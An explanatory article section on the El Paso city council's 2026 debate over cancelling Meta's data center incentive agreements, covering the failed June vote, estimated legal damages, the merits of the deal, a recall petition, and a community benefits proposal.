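Opposition grew in early 2026, after Meta had started building and the utility had proposed a gas plant for the campus. The council directed city staff to hold public meetings on a policy for future data centers, but many residents wanted to talk about Meta's. On April 2, city manager Dionne Mack said the council had not told staff to cancel the deal (City of El Paso, 2026). At the April 13 briefing, the council heard that ending the agreements without cause could expose the city to more than $1 billion in liability.

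On May 26, the council debated whether to stop recruiting very large data centers. Dozens of residents spoke, and many asked the council to cancel Meta's incentives as well. Canales, who had voted for the project in 2023, told them that even "massive tax revenue" did not make the trade-offs worthwhile.

A week later, Representatives Josh Acevedo and Lily Limón proposed ending the agreements. Acevedo objected to the campus's water use, its gas plant, and further data centers planned at Fort Bliss and across the New Mexico border. The city manager and city attorney replied on June 3 that a lawsuit could cost taxpayers millions of dollars without stopping the project. Mayor Renard Johnson said other businesses had called to ask whether the city would change their agreements too (KVIA's *City of El Paso says it can’t ‘simply cancel’ agreement with Meta* (2026)).

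The council considered the proposal, Item 37, on June 9. More than 150 people signed up to speak, and about 10 spoke for the project, many of them union workers, according to KRWG's *El Paso residents angry over data center deal and more* (2026). In *J.P. Morgan's financial stake in Meta's El Paso data center* (2026), Elyse Schupak of the consumer group Public Citizen supported the proposal and argued that the bank's stake in the campus created a major conflict of interest.

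After seven hours, Acevedo, Limón and Canales voted for the proposal. Alejandra Chávez, Cynthia Boyar Trejo, Deanna Maldonado-Rocha, Art Fierro and Ivan Niño voted against it (Que Onda Magazine's *El Paso City Council Keeps Meta Data Center Deal After Heated Debate*). Fierro had also supported the agreements in 2023.

### The legal risk

In *Potential legal impacts from breaking data center agreement*, Polk (2026) reports that the city's outside lawyers, Husch Blackwell, estimated damages of $370 million to $760 million. The city would also have to repay the $8.5 million for the land. Trejo compared those sums with the city's general fund of about $655 million for 2027.

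Opponents answered that Item 37 would only have started talks. An opinion piece by the radio station KYYW called it a vote "to have a conversation". Trejo replied that the item was about ending the agreements rather than improving them. The item's text supports both readings, because it directed staff to "initiate negotiations to terminate" the agreements. Talks alone would not have breached a contract, so the damages estimate applied only if the city later ended the agreements without Meta's consent. KRWG noted that even the proposal's supporters never clearly explained why Meta would agree to negotiate.

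The lower damages figure is close to the $365 million of city tax relief in the official estimate for five phases. If it mostly represents lost relief, canceling might cost the city little more than keeping the agreements, apart from legal fees, because the city would pay damages but then collect the full property tax. However, it would have to pay the damages at once and collect the tax over decades.

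Instead of seeking damages, Meta could ask a court to order the city to keep providing the tax relief, because the city waived its immunity from lawsuits as far as necessary to enforce the agreements. Both sides gave up claims for indirect losses except in cases such as bad faith or willful misconduct. Deliberately cancelling the agreements might fall within that exception, which could explain why the city warned of more than $1 billion in liability.

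Ending the incentives, as opponents wanted, would not have stopped construction, because Meta already owned the land and had the right to build on it. Meta would have paid more tax on the same campus.

### Whether El Paso got a good deal

Supporters point out that the land produced no property tax while the city owned it, so even 20% of the city's normal tax is new money, and the schools, college and hospital stand to receive far more. They argue that the forgone tax costs nothing because the campus would not be built without the incentives. The city accepted that premise in the 380 agreement, which records its understanding that Wurldwide would not build there otherwise.

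The city has not published evidence for that premise, and such contracts routinely include this language. Meta also needed land, water and fast access to power, so a smaller tax cut might have been enough, in which case the city gave up some revenue unnecessarily. Opponents also argue that no amount of revenue would compensate a desert city for the water used and the pollution.

Opponents' best argument about the deal itself is that the project changed after the council approved it. Meta first proposed an $800 million phase. The campus now has a $14 billion budget and a gas plant, and the job requirement is still 50. Supporters can correctly reply that the 2023 contracts openly allowed five phases of any size and that a larger campus pays more tax. But the council accepted unlimited tax relief without requiring more jobs or a new vote if the project grew.

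### After the vote

The day after the vote, Meta described the campus as a long-term investment in the community (Gallegos, 2026, *Meta says it will keep supporting projects in El Paso*). Soon afterward, Joshua Dagda, a former council candidate, filed notice of a petition to recall Trejo. He had 60 days to collect signatures equal to 20% of the votes cast in her election. A city spokeswoman said no such petition had led to a recall election in recent history (KVIA, *Cynthia Trejo responds to District 4 recall petition*).

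Trejo proposed a separate community benefits agreement with Meta, and the proposal went to the council on June 23. According to *City Council to vote to begin negotiating Community Benefits Agreement* (Griego, 2026), the agreement would include local hiring commitments for the 300 permanent jobs, a training center and sewer service for 214 nearby homes. Meta would also pay into funds to reduce emissions and help customers with higher electricity bills. If the council approved the talks, staff would have 45 days, until early August, to return with a draft.

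The city has little to bargain with because it has already sold the land, promised the tax relief and agreed to speed up permits. It also agreed not to pass rules that single out the project or the data center industry. Meta might still sign an agreement to improve its reputation or reduce opposition in other cases, such as those over electricity rates.

In July, the council approved El Paso's first policy framework for large data centers (Gallegos, 2026, *El Paso City Council approves data center policy framework*). It applies to future projects, where the city can ask for community benefits before it offers incentives. The June vote appears to be the council's last decision on ending Meta's incentives, so the 2023 terms still governed the campus in late 2026.
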